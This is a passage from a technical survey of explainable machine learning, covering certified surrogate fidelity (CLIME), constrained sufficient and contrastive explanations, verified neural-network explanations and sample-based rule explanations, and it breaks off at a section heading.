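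Dagum and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs at most a constant factor more samples than any method with the same guarantee, but that constant still matters when each sample is a query. Their algorithm works for any quantity between 0 and 1, and later researchers have designed estimators specifically for yes/no outcomes, such as whether the surrogate's label matches the classifier's. According to *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022), the Gamma Bernoulli Approximation Scheme had until then needed the fewest samples on average. Replacing CLIME's estimator with a newer one might therefore reduce the number of queries it needs.

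### Sampling compared with counting

Before CLIME, one could measure fidelity with a similar guarantee by *model counting*, which means counting the solutions of a formula. The formula encodes the classifier, the explanation and the region, so that its solutions are the inputs in the region on which the explanation agrees with the classifier. Dividing their number by the size of the region gives the fidelity. ApproxMC, the usual tool, estimates the count by dividing the solutions into cells, as the sampler UniGen3 does, counting those in one cell and multiplying by the number of cells. Model counting does not work for a black box because the formula has to include the classifier.

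Shrotri and colleagues compared the two approaches on 150 formulas from an earlier study of counting. The classifiers were *binarized neural networks* trained on census, reoffending and lending data. Their restricted values make such networks easy to translate into logic. The explanations were anchors, rules that fix a few feature values. CLIME's procedure was faster on every formula, by a geometric mean of 7.5 times, and its advantage grew as the researchers required a smaller tolerance and higher confidence.

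The figure of 7.5 is now dated, because *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a version of ApproxMC that counts considerably more efficiently. It handles the constraints of binarized networks directly, without the extra variables needed to translate them into ordinary clauses. The test was also probably easy for the sampler, because the region only fixes some feature values. On a formula for which UniGen3 needs hours, sampling would take up most of the running time. But the comparison shows that a method that can only query the classifier is not necessarily slower than one that can read it.

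### Narrowing the region until the surrogate fits

In experiments with the bank data, Shrotri and colleagues asked why a client the bank had never contacted would decline a term deposit. They trained ten random forests, with an average accuracy of 90%, and explained 100 decisions from each. The average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with the integrity constraints. When they also restricted the region to clients the bank had never contacted, the average fidelity rose to 0.98.

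The constraints also changed the explanations. Without constraints, the top five features were the number of previous contacts, the time since the last one, call duration, the previous outcome and whether the client had a housing loan. Three of these are the contact features, which the user's constraint fixes. With all the constraints, the top five were age, the type of contact, call duration, personal loan and month.

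Integrity constraints alone changed the explanation but barely changed its score. For one client, the unconstrained top five features included all three about previous contacts, while the constrained top five included only one. This is probably because the constraints tie the three together, so one can largely stand in for the others. The two surrogates had fidelities of 0.91 and 0.90, and Shrotri and colleagues suggest treating them as equally good. That is too generous to the unconstrained surrogate, because its score was measured over a region that includes impossible clients. A fairer test would score both surrogates on permitted clients only.

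The contrast was larger on the Adult data, where Shrotri and colleagues again trained ten random forests, with an average accuracy of 83%, and restricted the region to men without a college degree. Average fidelity was only 0.68, but it rose to 0.98 when they also required capital gains and losses to both be unknown. LIME would have presented the poor surrogate in the same format as the good one, so a user without the fidelity score could not have told them apart.

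Shrotri and colleagues also used constraints on the distance from the original input to help expose a classifier built to hide its bias, something a fidelity score alone could not have done.

In these experiments, the researchers chose a region and then measured the fidelity. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* instead starts with an explanation and a minimum fidelity, then queries the classifier to look for the largest cube around the input in which, with high probability, the explanation meets that minimum. This saves the user some trial and error. But a cube is a kind of box, so it cannot express a relation such as the student rule.

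### High fidelity in a region with one label

If a classifier gives the same label to 98% of a region, a surrogate that always outputs that label has a fidelity of 0.98 and would pass certification without using any of the features. Fidelity alone therefore cannot show whether the rise from 0.68 to 0.98 on the Adult data means that a linear model describes the narrower region well, or only that the forests predict a low income for nearly everyone in it.

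A baseline does. Burger proposes *Target-Model Skill*, a score that compares the surrogate g with a simple reference predictor r:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)},$$

where D measures the average disagreement with the classifier f. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the surrogate is no better than the reference, and a negative value means that it is worse. If D is the share of inputs with different labels and the reference is the best constant label, the student example gives these scores:

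| Region | Fidelity of "yes if under 35" | Fidelity of the best constant label | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | 6/8 | 6/8 ("no") | 0 |
| Permitted by the student rule | 4/5 | 3/5 ("no") | 0.5 |
| Permitted and unmarried | 3/3 | 2/3 ("yes") | 1 |

Across all eight inputs, the surrogate has a fidelity of 75%, no better than answering "no" every time. If the classifier gives only one label in the region, the constant-answer reference is perfect and the skill is undefined, so the user at least knows there is nothing to explain there.

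CLIME could estimate this baseline from the labels it already collects to certify the surrogate. Shrotri and colleagues point out that their procedure can estimate the average of any yes/no quantity over the region. One such quantity is whether the classifier outputs "yes", and its average determines how often the best constant label would match the classifier.

### Agreement near the case

CLIME fits its surrogate mainly to inputs near the case being explained, but the certificate weights every permitted input equally. A surrogate may therefore score well over the whole region but match the classifier poorly near that case.

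Burger tested for this in 2026 with a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Burger chose 50 locations where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random perturbations around each, and evaluated it on 4,500 new ones. Disagreement here is the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities. The reference is a constant equal to the network's average probability over the 3,000 perturbations used for fitting.

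| Distance from the case | Share of perturbations | Squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The gap was twice as large near the case as it was overall, and only about one perturbation in 23 fell close enough to show this. At the case itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger found almost identical gaps when surrogates were fitted to the network's probabilities instead of its labels, so the gaps did not arise because labels carry less detail than probabilities.

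The design probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for CLIME, because every case lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, and the surrogates gave no extra weight to nearby perturbations. CLIME does give them extra weight, but its certificate would not show whether this improved the match near the case. A user who cares about the neighborhood of the case can certify the surrogate again with a constraint on distance.

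### The same labels from different weights

The certificate covers the surrogate's labels but not the weights shown to the user, and many sets of weights can produce the same labels. In the region of permitted, unmarried people, only student status and age group vary, and the classifier outputs "yes" for anyone under 35. A surrogate with a weight of 1 on "under 35" labels all three inputs correctly. So does one with weights of 0.6 on "under 35" and 0.9 on "student". It scores the student 1.5, the non-student under 35 0.6, and the non-student aged 35 or over 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives the right labels. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity, yet the second gives the most weight to student status, which the classifier doesn't use. Least squares would select the first surrogate in this small case, but with dozens of related features and a limited sample, the result is less predictable.

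*S-LIME* (2021) attributes much of the instability of LIME's explanations to the random perturbations. Burger's experiments on the Adult data suggest how large this effect is. The classifier was a random forest of 100 trees that used six features. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted several surrogates to samples of 1,500 inputs drawn from the person's 150 nearest neighbors in the data, and tested them on 50 other real records close to the person. When Burger only redrew the sample from the same neighbors, the highest-ranked feature changed in 8% of cases. The average squared gap between surrogate and forest was 0.00642 for both samples.

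Burger also shuffled the features, which breaks the relations between them but keeps each feature's own values:

| Sample used for fitting | Highest-ranked feature changed | Squared gap on real neighbors | Error at the case itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (baseline) | – | 0.00642 | 0.043 |
| Whole records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.00642 | 0.044 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 | 0.034 |
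| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 | 0.034 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 | 0.034 |

Shuffling more than doubled how often the top feature changed but hardly affected fidelity. The shuffled samples also gave smaller errors at the case being explained. A user with only the fidelity scores would have had no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Realistic combinations of features did not make Burger's surrogates more faithful, just as integrity constraints did not raise fidelity on the bank data. This is a mild warning about the benefits of such constraints. However, shuffling among close neighbors may create few strange records. A detector for unusual inputs flagged 4.8% of the fully shuffled records and 4.2% of those kept whole. Shuffling across the entire population could have a much larger effect.

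A constraint that links two features is probably worth writing only when the link is strong. In another test, Burger perturbed points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95 and counted how many of the perturbed points landed where the distribution has low density. At a medium noise level, 38.3% did with independent noise and 1.2% with noise that preserved the correlation, compared with 9.8% of genuine points. For two features of the breast tumor data with a correlation of 0.31, the choice of noise made almost no difference (7.5% against 7.3%).

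Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the perturbations and the stability of the weights separately. CLIME certifies fidelity, and its perturbations are valid as far as the user's constraints are correct. The user can check stability by running CLIME several times with new samples and comparing the weights, but this check carries no guarantee.

### Trading size against accuracy

When fidelity is low, the user can narrow the region or fit a more complex surrogate, such as a decision tree with more questions, which is harder to read. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, let the user choose how to trade fidelity against readability. Their method scores each candidate surrogate on accuracy, which is how often it matches the classifier on sampled inputs, and *explainability*, which is how easy it is to read.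 A candidate is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The method returns one candidate for every Pareto-optimal combination of scores.

In the main example, the black box decides whether an aircraft taxiing along a runway can rely on its camera, given the clouds, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. One explanation had an accuracy of 0.94 and an explainability of 0.71. A second was slightly less accurate (0.90) but much more explainable (0.89), and a third had the highest explainability (0.95) but an accuracy of only 0.61. According to the second explanation, the aircraft can rely on its camera at any hour if it starts within 0.5 meters of the centerline, but only in the morning if it starts within 2.5 meters. A method that optimizes a single combined score would have returned only one of these three explanations.

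The method finds each candidate with a MaxSAT solver, which becomes slow as the number of features grows. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, settle for a weaker property that is easier to check. They restrict the surrogates to decision trees with at most B questions. A tree D with m questions has the explainability score

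$$\mathcal{E}(D)=(B-m)(W+1)+\sum_{j} i_j w_j,$$

where w_j is the user's preference for feature j, i_j is the number of questions about it, and W is the largest preference. Suppose B is 5 and the preferences are 4 for time of day, 3 for position and 1 for clouds. A tree that asks once about time and once about position scores 3 × 5 + 4 + 3 = 22. Adding a question about clouds lowers the score to 2 × 5 + 8 = 18. An unused question is always worth more than any question about a feature, so removing a question from a tree always raises its score. A larger tree can still beat a smaller one if it uses preferred features: a tree that asks only about clouds scores 4 × 5 + 1 = 21.

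The search first uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds many trees question by question and keeps the best ones it finds. A SAT solver then looks for a tree that beats a given candidate by no more than a set margin on each measure. If the solver finds one, that tree replaces the candidate and the search continues. If the solver proves that none exists, the candidate is *locally* Pareto-optimal, though a tree that beats it by more than the margin may still exist.

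Joshi and colleagues gave their program 20 minutes per problem. The older MaxSAT method could finish two of their four main problems in that time. On those two, the tree search alone found eight of the twelve Pareto-optimal combinations. On the other two, the older method returned nothing, while the new program returned at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal.

The guaranteed accuracy is much lower than the measured accuracy. The tolerance was 0.25 with 90% confidence, so a tree with a measured accuracy of 0.918 is guaranteed to match the classifier on only about 67% of inputs. The tolerance is this wide because the search picks the trees that do best on the sample, and the guarantee has to hold for every tree it could have picked. For the runway problem, the published margins imply a sample of about 435 inputs. A new sample of that size, drawn after the user had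 chosen a tree, would estimate that tree's accuracy to within about 0.06 at the same confidence level. Scoring the chosen tree on new inputs, as CLIME does after fitting a surrogate, would therefore improve the guarantee with little extra work.

Both of these methods accept limits on the form of the explanation but not constraints on the inputs. However, they learn from random samples of the classifier's behavior, so a user could draw those samples from a constrained region with the samplers that CLIME uses. The accuracy and its guarantee would then apply to that region.

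## Explanations proved by logical solvers under constraints

If a solver proves that being unmarried and under 35 guarantees a "yes", then every permitted input that meets both conditions gets a "yes". By contrast, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.98 disagrees with the classifier on 2% of the region, and its certificate doesn't identify which inputs these are. The solver needs the classifier itself as a formula to prove a guarantee, so these methods generally cannot explain a black box.

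MACE, the counterfactual method that uses an SMT solver, already relies on such formulas, and the same translations work here. Yu and colleagues translate three kinds of classifier: *decision lists*, in which the first if-then rule that applies sets the label; *boosted trees*, which add up weights from many small trees; and binarized neural networks. Proofs can help even with models considered easy to read. According to Marques-Silva, the explanations that decision trees and lists provide by themselves can be arbitrarily redundant. For example, the path through a tree may test features that made no difference to the decision.

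### Definitions with and without constraints

Let v be the case to explain, with feature values v₁, …, vₙ and label c, and let τ(x) be the classifier's label for input x. A *sufficient explanation* is a set X of features for which

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\wedge\varphi(x)\Bigr)\rightarrow \tau(x)=c,$$

and from which no feature can be removed without making this false. In words, every permitted input that agrees with the case on the features in X has the label c. A *contrastive explanation* is a set Y of features for which

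$$\exists x:\ \bigwedge_{i\notin Y}(x_i=v_i)\wedge\varphi(x)\wedge\tau(x)\neq c,$$

again with no feature to spare. Here, some permitted input differs from the case only on features in Y and has another label. The unconstrained definitions are the same without φ(x).

In the student example, the classifier outputs "yes" for unmarried people under 35, and the case is an unmarried student under 35. The student rule changes both kinds of explanation:

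| | Without the student rule | With the student rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {unmarried, under 35} | {unmarried, under 35} and {student} |
| Contrastive | {marital status} and {age} | {student status, marital status} and {student status, age} |

Under the rule, every student is unmarried and under 35, so being a student guarantees a "yes". Changing only a student's marital status would produce a married student, which the rule forbids, so a contrastive explanation must also change student status.

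Each contrastive explanation in the table shares a feature with every sufficient explanation in the same column. The contrastive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal sets of features that do this, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues show that this relation also holds under constraints, so programs that use it to list all the explanations of a decision still work.

"Smallest" has two meanings in this literature. An explanation is *subset-minimal* if no feature can be dropped from it, and *cardinality-minimal* if no other explanation has fewer features. Both sufficient explanations in the right-hand column are subset-minimal, but only {student} is cardinality-minimal. Most programs search for subset-minimal explanations because they are easier to find.

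### Dropping features one at a time

Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, give the standard algorithm for finding a sufficient explanation:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Pick a feature and ask whether any permitted input agrees with the case on the other remaining features but has a different label.
3. If there is no such input, drop the feature. Otherwise, keep it.
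4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

Step 2 takes one solver call, so a case with n features takes n calls. The final set is sufficient because no step removes a feature that was needed. It is also subset-minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature only if the set would be insufficient without it, and removing other features later cannot make that smaller set sufficient. So no feature can be dropped from the final set.

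The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the features. In the student example, if the algorithm tests student status first, it drops that feature and returns {unmarried, under 35}. If it tests marital status and age first, it drops both and returns {student}.

Existing algorithms can handle constraints. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that explaining a "yes" from classifier τ under constraints φ is the same as explaining, without constraints, a classifier that outputs "yes" whenever τ does or φ is false. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, arrive at the same formula by treating the classifier as undefined on forbidden inputs. They argue that classifiers that agree on every permitted input should have the same explanations.

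Gorji and Rubin show that the alternative, labelling every forbidden input "no", never gives shorter explanations and can give longer ones. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" for everyone under 35, and the constraints forbid married students. If married students are labelled "no", "under 35" no longer guarantees a "yes", so the explanation has to add "unmarried" to exclude people who cannot exist.

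In the paper's main example, a company uses a classifier to decide which graduates to interview, based on which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence (AI). The classifier accepts a student who took only probability and AI. Without constraints, the only sufficient explanation is that the student took probability and AI but not logic. The university requires probability for the AI course, so with constraints the explanation shrinks to "took AI but not logic". A student who took all four courses has two explanations without constraints, "logic and knowledge representation" and "probability and knowledge representation". The university's rules reduce both to "knowledge representation".

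### Shorter sufficient explanations, longer contrastive ones

Yu and colleagues prove that every unconstrained sufficient explanation contains a constrained one. A set of features that guarantees the label for all inputs also guarantees it for the permitted ones. The deletion algorithm can start from that set and may drop more features.

The argument is reversed for contrastive explanations. If a permitted change to some features alters the label, the same change also alters it without the constraints. Every constrained contrastive explanation therefore contains an unconstrained one and is at least as long. If all permitted inputs have the same label, no constrained contrastive explanation exists.

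Despite the result for sufficient explanations, an explanation found under constraints can be longer than one found without them. Suppose a record states whether a student answered each of 19 exam questions correctly and whether the student passed. The constraint is that a student passes exactly when at least 10 answers are correct, and the classifier outputs "yes" for anyone who passed. Without the constraint, {passed} is the only sufficient explanation for a student who got everything right. With the constraint, any ten correct answers are sufficient too. If the deletion algorithm tests "passed" first, it drops that feature and returns ten features instead of one. To guarantee an explanation no longer than the unconstrained one, a program has to find the unconstrained one first and then continue deleting under the constraint.

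### How much the explanations change in practice

Yu and colleagues measured these effects on the datasets from which they had extracted rules, using only rules with at most five parts. They explained every test record. The table gives the average number of features, out of 65, in the smallest explanation for the Adult census data:

| Classifier | Sufficient, without rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
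|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Without the rules, changing one feature was enough to alter any given decision of the decision list. The rules excluded many of those changes as impossible, so the unconstrained explanations had made the decisions look easier to change than they were. The effect varied by dataset and classifier. For boosted trees on lending data, sufficient explanations shrank only from 1.99 features to 1.80. The most extreme cases across all the datasets were a sufficient explanation that fell from 17 features to 2 and a contrastive one that grew from 1 to 15.

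The explanations were fast to compute. Averaged over all the datasets, a sufficient explanation for decision lists took 2 milliseconds without rules and 1 with them. The times were 80 and 82 milliseconds for boosted trees, and 196 and 152 for binarized networks. Contrastive explanations took longer with rules than without, for example 151 milliseconds instead of 97 for boosted trees. LIME, which only approximates, was slower than the proofs of sufficient explanations in this test, taking 3.8, 0.1 and 15.6 seconds respectively. But the models were small. The boosted trees had 25 trees of depth three per class, and the largest networks had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 units.

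The researchers also tested whether the features that other methods highlight are enough to guarantee the decision. For LIME, they used the features whose weights supported the decision. On decision lists, 6% of LIME's explanations were sufficient over all inputs, and 31% were sufficient over the inputs that satisfy the rules. For SHAP, the figure rose from 49% to 92%. Many of the failures therefore depended on inputs that the rules exclude. The test is harsh on LIME and SHAP, which aren't designed to find sufficient sets, but a reader who takes their top features as a complete reason will often be wrong.

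As before, each shortened explanation is proved only for people who satisfy the extracted rules that it relies on.

### Superfluous explanations

A constrained explanation can name a feature that the classifier never uses. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of a flu medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone who has flu and isn't pregnant. Bob, who has flu, gets the medicine. One sufficient explanation is that he has flu and isn't pregnant. Under the constraint that men are not pregnant, another is that he has flu and is a man, although the prescribing rule doesn't mention sex.

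*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* calls such explanations superfluous and proposes keeping only *coverage-based* ones. The *coverage* of an explanation is the set of permitted inputs that have the feature values it names. A sufficient explanation is coverage-based if no other sufficient explanation for the same decision has a coverage that strictly contains its own. In the student example, {student} covers one of the five permitted inputs. {Unmarried, under 35} covers that input and also the unmarried non-student under 35, so only {unmarried, under 35} remains.

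The number of explanations removed can be exponential. The exam example is an instance of a general construction in the same paper. For the student with 19 correct answers, any ten of them form a sufficient explanation, which gives 92,378 explanations that each cover 512 permitted records. {Passed} covers 262,144 records, including all those covered by the ten-answer explanations, so it is the only coverage-based explanation.

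Two explanations can also have the same coverage. In the bank data, "never contacted", "time since last contact undefined" and "previous outcome unknown" are always true together, so an explanation could use any of the three. The paper's strictest version keeps only one explanation from each group with the same coverage.

Gorji and Rubin considered a similar requirement but rejected it because it can remove the most concise explanations. In the student example, the remaining explanation is twice as long as the one removed. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants the shortest guarantee, "you are a student", or one that also explains decisions about people who are not students, "you are unmarried and under 35".

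However, coverage does not reliably show which features a classifier uses. Suppose a second classifier outputs "yes" for all students and for all unmarried people under 35. It agrees with the first classifier on all five permitted inputs, so the two have the same sufficient explanations and the same coverage. The coverage criterion removes {student} for both, although the second classifier uses student status. They differ only on forbidden inputs, such as a married student, so an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a feature may have to try inputs that cannot occur.

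### The cost of checking coverage

A set of features is not sufficient if some permitted input has the same values for those features but a different label. Problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly from a counterexample like this belong to the class *co-NP*. Checking sufficiency is as hard as any problem in that class, but a solver can do it in one call.

Checking coverage is harder. Showing that an explanation is not coverage-based requires finding another explanation that covers more and proving that it is sufficient, and that proof is itself a co-NP problem. The check has the form "for every explanation that covers more, there is an input that shows it is not sufficient". Problems of this form belong to a class at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one level above NP and co-NP, and the coverage check is among the hardest problems in that class. Under standard assumptions,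 no method can solve all problems in the class with a polynomial number of SAT calls.

Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most n of these harder checks, where n is the number of features. The search starts from any sufficient explanation and replaces it whenever it finds one with greater coverage. The number of replacements is limited because each one fixes fewer feature values, counting those implied by the constraints. In the example, {student} fixes all three values, whereas {unmarried, under 35} fixes only two.

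### Classifiers that are easier to explain

For some classifiers, the deletion algorithm doesn't need a hard search. A classifier is *monotone* if raising a feature's value never changes a "yes" to a "no". The classifier in the student example is monotone if "unmarried" and "under 35" are coded as 1. To check whether a set of features guarantees a "yes", a program only has to test the lowest permitted input that agrees with the case on those features. If that input gets a "yes", so does every other permitted input that agrees with the case on them.

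This works only if a lowest permitted input exists. Cooper and Marques-Silva require the constraint to be *min-closed*, which means that taking the lower value of each feature from any two permitted inputs must give another permitted input. The student rule is min-closed with this coding. To test {student}, the program finds the lowest permitted input with student = 1. The rule sets the other two features to 1, and the classifier outputs "yes", which proves that {student} is sufficient.

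The program needs only the classifier's label for that one input, so in principle it could prove sufficient explanations for a black box with one query per feature if the user knows the classifier is monotone. A bank might know this because it required monotonicity. Cooper and Marques-Silva note that monotonicity can prevent a model from favoring a less qualified candidate, and that developers have imposed it even on neural networks.

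Explaining a "no" uses the highest permitted input instead, so the constraint has to be *max-closed*, which is the same condition with higher values. A rule that a client may receive at most one of two subsidies is min-closed but not max-closed, since taking the higher values from two permitted clients can produce one with both subsidies. Under this rule, a monotone classifier's approvals are easy to explain, but the shortcut doesn't work for its refusals.

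### Larger neural networks

For an ordinary neural network, each step of the deletion algorithm needs a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region changes the label. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. Researchers usually keep this time manageable by limiting the region to a small ball around the case.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, which speeds up the deletion algorithm in three ways. It tests groups of features together and switches to single features when that is likely to be faster. It reuses the verifier's division of the previous problem, since consecutive problems differ by only a few features. When looking for an input with another label, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous step and varies only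 the newly added features. On traffic sign images, with a network of 100 units, FaVeX took 30 seconds per image, compared with 688 for testing one pixel at a time and 477 for an earlier method based on groups.

Larger networks still take much longer. These are FaVeX's average results on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels:

| Units in the network | Largest change to a pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
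|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the balls differ in size and the explanations for the two larger networks meet a looser definition. Those two networks were trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. Readers learn little from an explanation with more than half the pixels, as in the last row.

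The looser definition deals with timeouts. De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier 60 seconds per problem on the larger networks, and it often failed to finish. The usual approach is to keep any unresolved pixel in the explanation and hold it fixed. The guarantee remains valid, but the explanation may not be minimal. With the 25,000-unit network, this approach took 45 minutes per image. The explanations averaged 248 pixels, and the verifier had not found a label-changing input for any of them.

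Under the new definition, an unresolved pixel stays in the explanation, but the verifier may vary it in later problems, which makes inputs that change the label easier to find. FaVeX found such inputs for 160 of 255 pixels and reported the rest as unknown. This helps the user tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't prove that all 160 pixels are necessary, because some of the label-changing inputs also varied unknown pixels. In a nine-feature example in the paper, the new definition gave an explanation with four features, only three of which were needed under the usual definition.

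### Networks built from separate parts

Proofs also take less computation when the classifier has a simpler structure. A *neural additive model* computes a score for each feature with a small network and adds up the scores. A verifier can find the largest reduction in the total that changing each feature could cause. Suppose the total is 3, a positive total means "yes", and four features could reduce it by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 4. The first three can vary together without changing the decision, since they reduce the total by at most 2.7. The fourth feature alone is therefore a cardinality-minimal sufficient explanation. The number of verifier calls grows linearly with the size of the model.

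These models cannot represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only for people with low incomes. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies models that add up scores for small groups of features. It proves that finding a cardinality-minimal explanation for such models is as hard as for general networks, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the groups stay below a fixed size. The problem is hard because a feature can belong to several groups, so its effects on them have to be considered together.

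They propose two solutions. One is to require a stronger guarantee, one that holds even if a feature takes different values in different groups at the same time. This makes the groups independent again, but the explanation may include more features than necessary. The other is to train a model whose overlapping groups merge into small separate blocks, and then find the smallest explanation exactly.

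The second method gave shorter explanations than the deletion algorithm on all nine datasets. On German credit data, its explanations used 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds. The deletion algorithm's explanations used 66% and took 3,064 seconds when it tested features in a fixed order, or 55% and 1,620 seconds when it tested the least sensitive features first. Subset-minimal explanations can therefore be much longer than the shortest possible ones.

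Explanation time rises quickly as feature groups get larger. On bicycle rental data, models with groups of two, three and four features had accuracies of 91.6%, 91.8% and 93.0%. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds with groups of two to 914 seconds with groups of three. With groups of four, a usable explanation was found within an hour for only 32% of cases.

### A small ball or the whole input space

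Most of these experiments used balls in which a continuous feature could change by at most 0.1 standard deviations, or one year if the feature is age and its standard deviation is ten years. An explanation proved in such a ball guarantees the decision only if all the other features stay almost the same, a much weaker claim than most people would understand by "these features determined the decision".

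Refaeli and colleagues tested what happens without this limit on a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 61 test patients. They used the method with the stronger guarantee and let each continuous feature take any value within its range in the training data:

| Region | Share of features in the explanation | Time per patient | Patients explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball | 29.1% | 130.5 seconds | 61 of 61 |
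| Full range of values | 61.2% | 303.0 seconds | 60 of 61 |

The average explanation grew from about four features to eight. The full range includes combinations of values that no patient could have, so integrity constraints might make the explanations shorter again. But the method is fast because it can treat the groups of features separately, which it could not do if a constraint linked features in different groups. Merging the linked groups should restore the speed if the merged groups stay small.

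### Explanations that hold most of the time

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that relaxing the guarantee often makes an explanation harder to find. A relaxed guarantee might require the same label for 95% of the permitted inputs that match the explanation, instead of all of them. They describe each kind of explanation by a function v(S), the probability that the explanation holds when it uses the set of features S, and look for a small S with v(S) ≥ δ, where δ is 1 for a proof.

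The deletion algorithm relies on the fact that adding a feature to a sufficient explanation never makes it insufficient. This is no longer true when δ is below 1. For example, a married non-student under 35 gets a "no". If all five permitted inputs are equally likely, 60% of them get a "no" when no features are fixed. Fixing "under 35" lowers this to 33%, because two of the three people under 35 get a "yes". With δ = 0.55, a program that tests marital status first has to keep it, since only 50% of non-students under 35 get a "no". It then drops the other two features and returns {married}, even though the empty set already satisfies the 55% requirement.

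A second pass would fix this example but not the general problem. Finding a subset-minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, although it takes polynomial time when δ = 1. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the relaxed problem remains NP-hard even if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

Explanations of the classifier as a whole are easier to find. Here, v(S) is the share of inputs with the same values on S as a given case that also have its label, averaged over all cases. Adding a feature can never lower this average. In the student example, with the five permitted inputs equally likely, it is 0.52 with no features, 0.73 with marital status and 1 with marital status and age. The deletion algorithm therefore works, and on a fixed dataset it takes polynomial time for any classifier that is fast to run. It needs only the classifier's labels for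 the records, so it can be applied to a black box. But its result describes which features matter across the dataset and doesn't explain why a particular application failed.

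## Rules learned from queries alone, with statistical guarantees

Even if a user can only query the classifier, a program can propose a short if-then rule, query the classifier on inputs that match it, and count how often the label stays the same. This gives an estimate of how reliable the rule is, not a proof that it always holds. The best-known such method is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. For an approved loan application, Anchors might return "if income is at least $65,000 and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 30%, then approve".

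Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds feature values from the case one at a time, keeping only the most promising rules after each round. It estimates each rule's *precision*, the share of matching inputs that get the same label, and stops when the precision exceeds a threshold the user sets. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that reaching the threshold is trivial, because a rule that lists every feature of the case matches only that case. The hard part is finding a short rule, which Anchors doesn't guarantee.

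### Explanations that are sufficient on a sample

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* proposes a simpler approach, which treats a sample of m permitted inputs as if it were the whole region. The program queries the classifier once on each input in the sample. It then runs the usual deletion algorithm for sufficient explanations, but checks each shortened explanation against the m labels instead of calling a solver. Each of the n checks compares up to n features in m records, so the algorithm takes O(mn²) time. With 10,000 records and the 65 features of the Adult encoding, that is about 42 million comparisons and no further queries. Finding an explanation with maximal coverage in the sample takes O(m²n²) time.

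The result is valid only for the sample. In the student example, suppose the sample contains every permitted record except the married non-student under 35. Everyone under 35 in the sample then gets a "yes", so "under 35" looks sufficient, although the missing person would get a "no". Selecting by coverage keeps this false explanation because it covers two records in the sample, and discards "student", which covers only one but is true in the whole region.

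If the program draws the sample at random from the region, a standard argument from learning theory limits the damage. There are 2ⁿ sets of features that the algorithm could return. With probability at least 1−δ, every set that passes the check on the sample has the following property: the inputs that match it but have a different label make up at most

$$\frac{n\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

of the region. For 10,000 records, 65 features and δ = 0.05, this is 0.48%. But an explanation that matches only 1% of the region could then still be wrong for almost half of the inputs it matches.

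Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a mouse a mammal, and the explanation is that mice milk their young. It labels an eagle a non-mammal, and the explanation is that eagles lay eggs. Both explanations can be correct for every animal in a sample, but a platypus matches both because it milks its young and lays eggs. The paper calls the absence of such conflicts *coherence*. Explanations proved for the whole region are always coherent, because an input that matched explanations for two different labels would need both labels.

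The student example contains a case like the platypus. In the incomplete sample, "under 35" explains a "yes" and "married" explains a "no", and the missing record matches both. A SAT solver could look for a permitted input that matches the explanations of two opposite decisions, and a single query on that input would show that at least one of the explanations is false. The paper does not test this check.

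### Precision error

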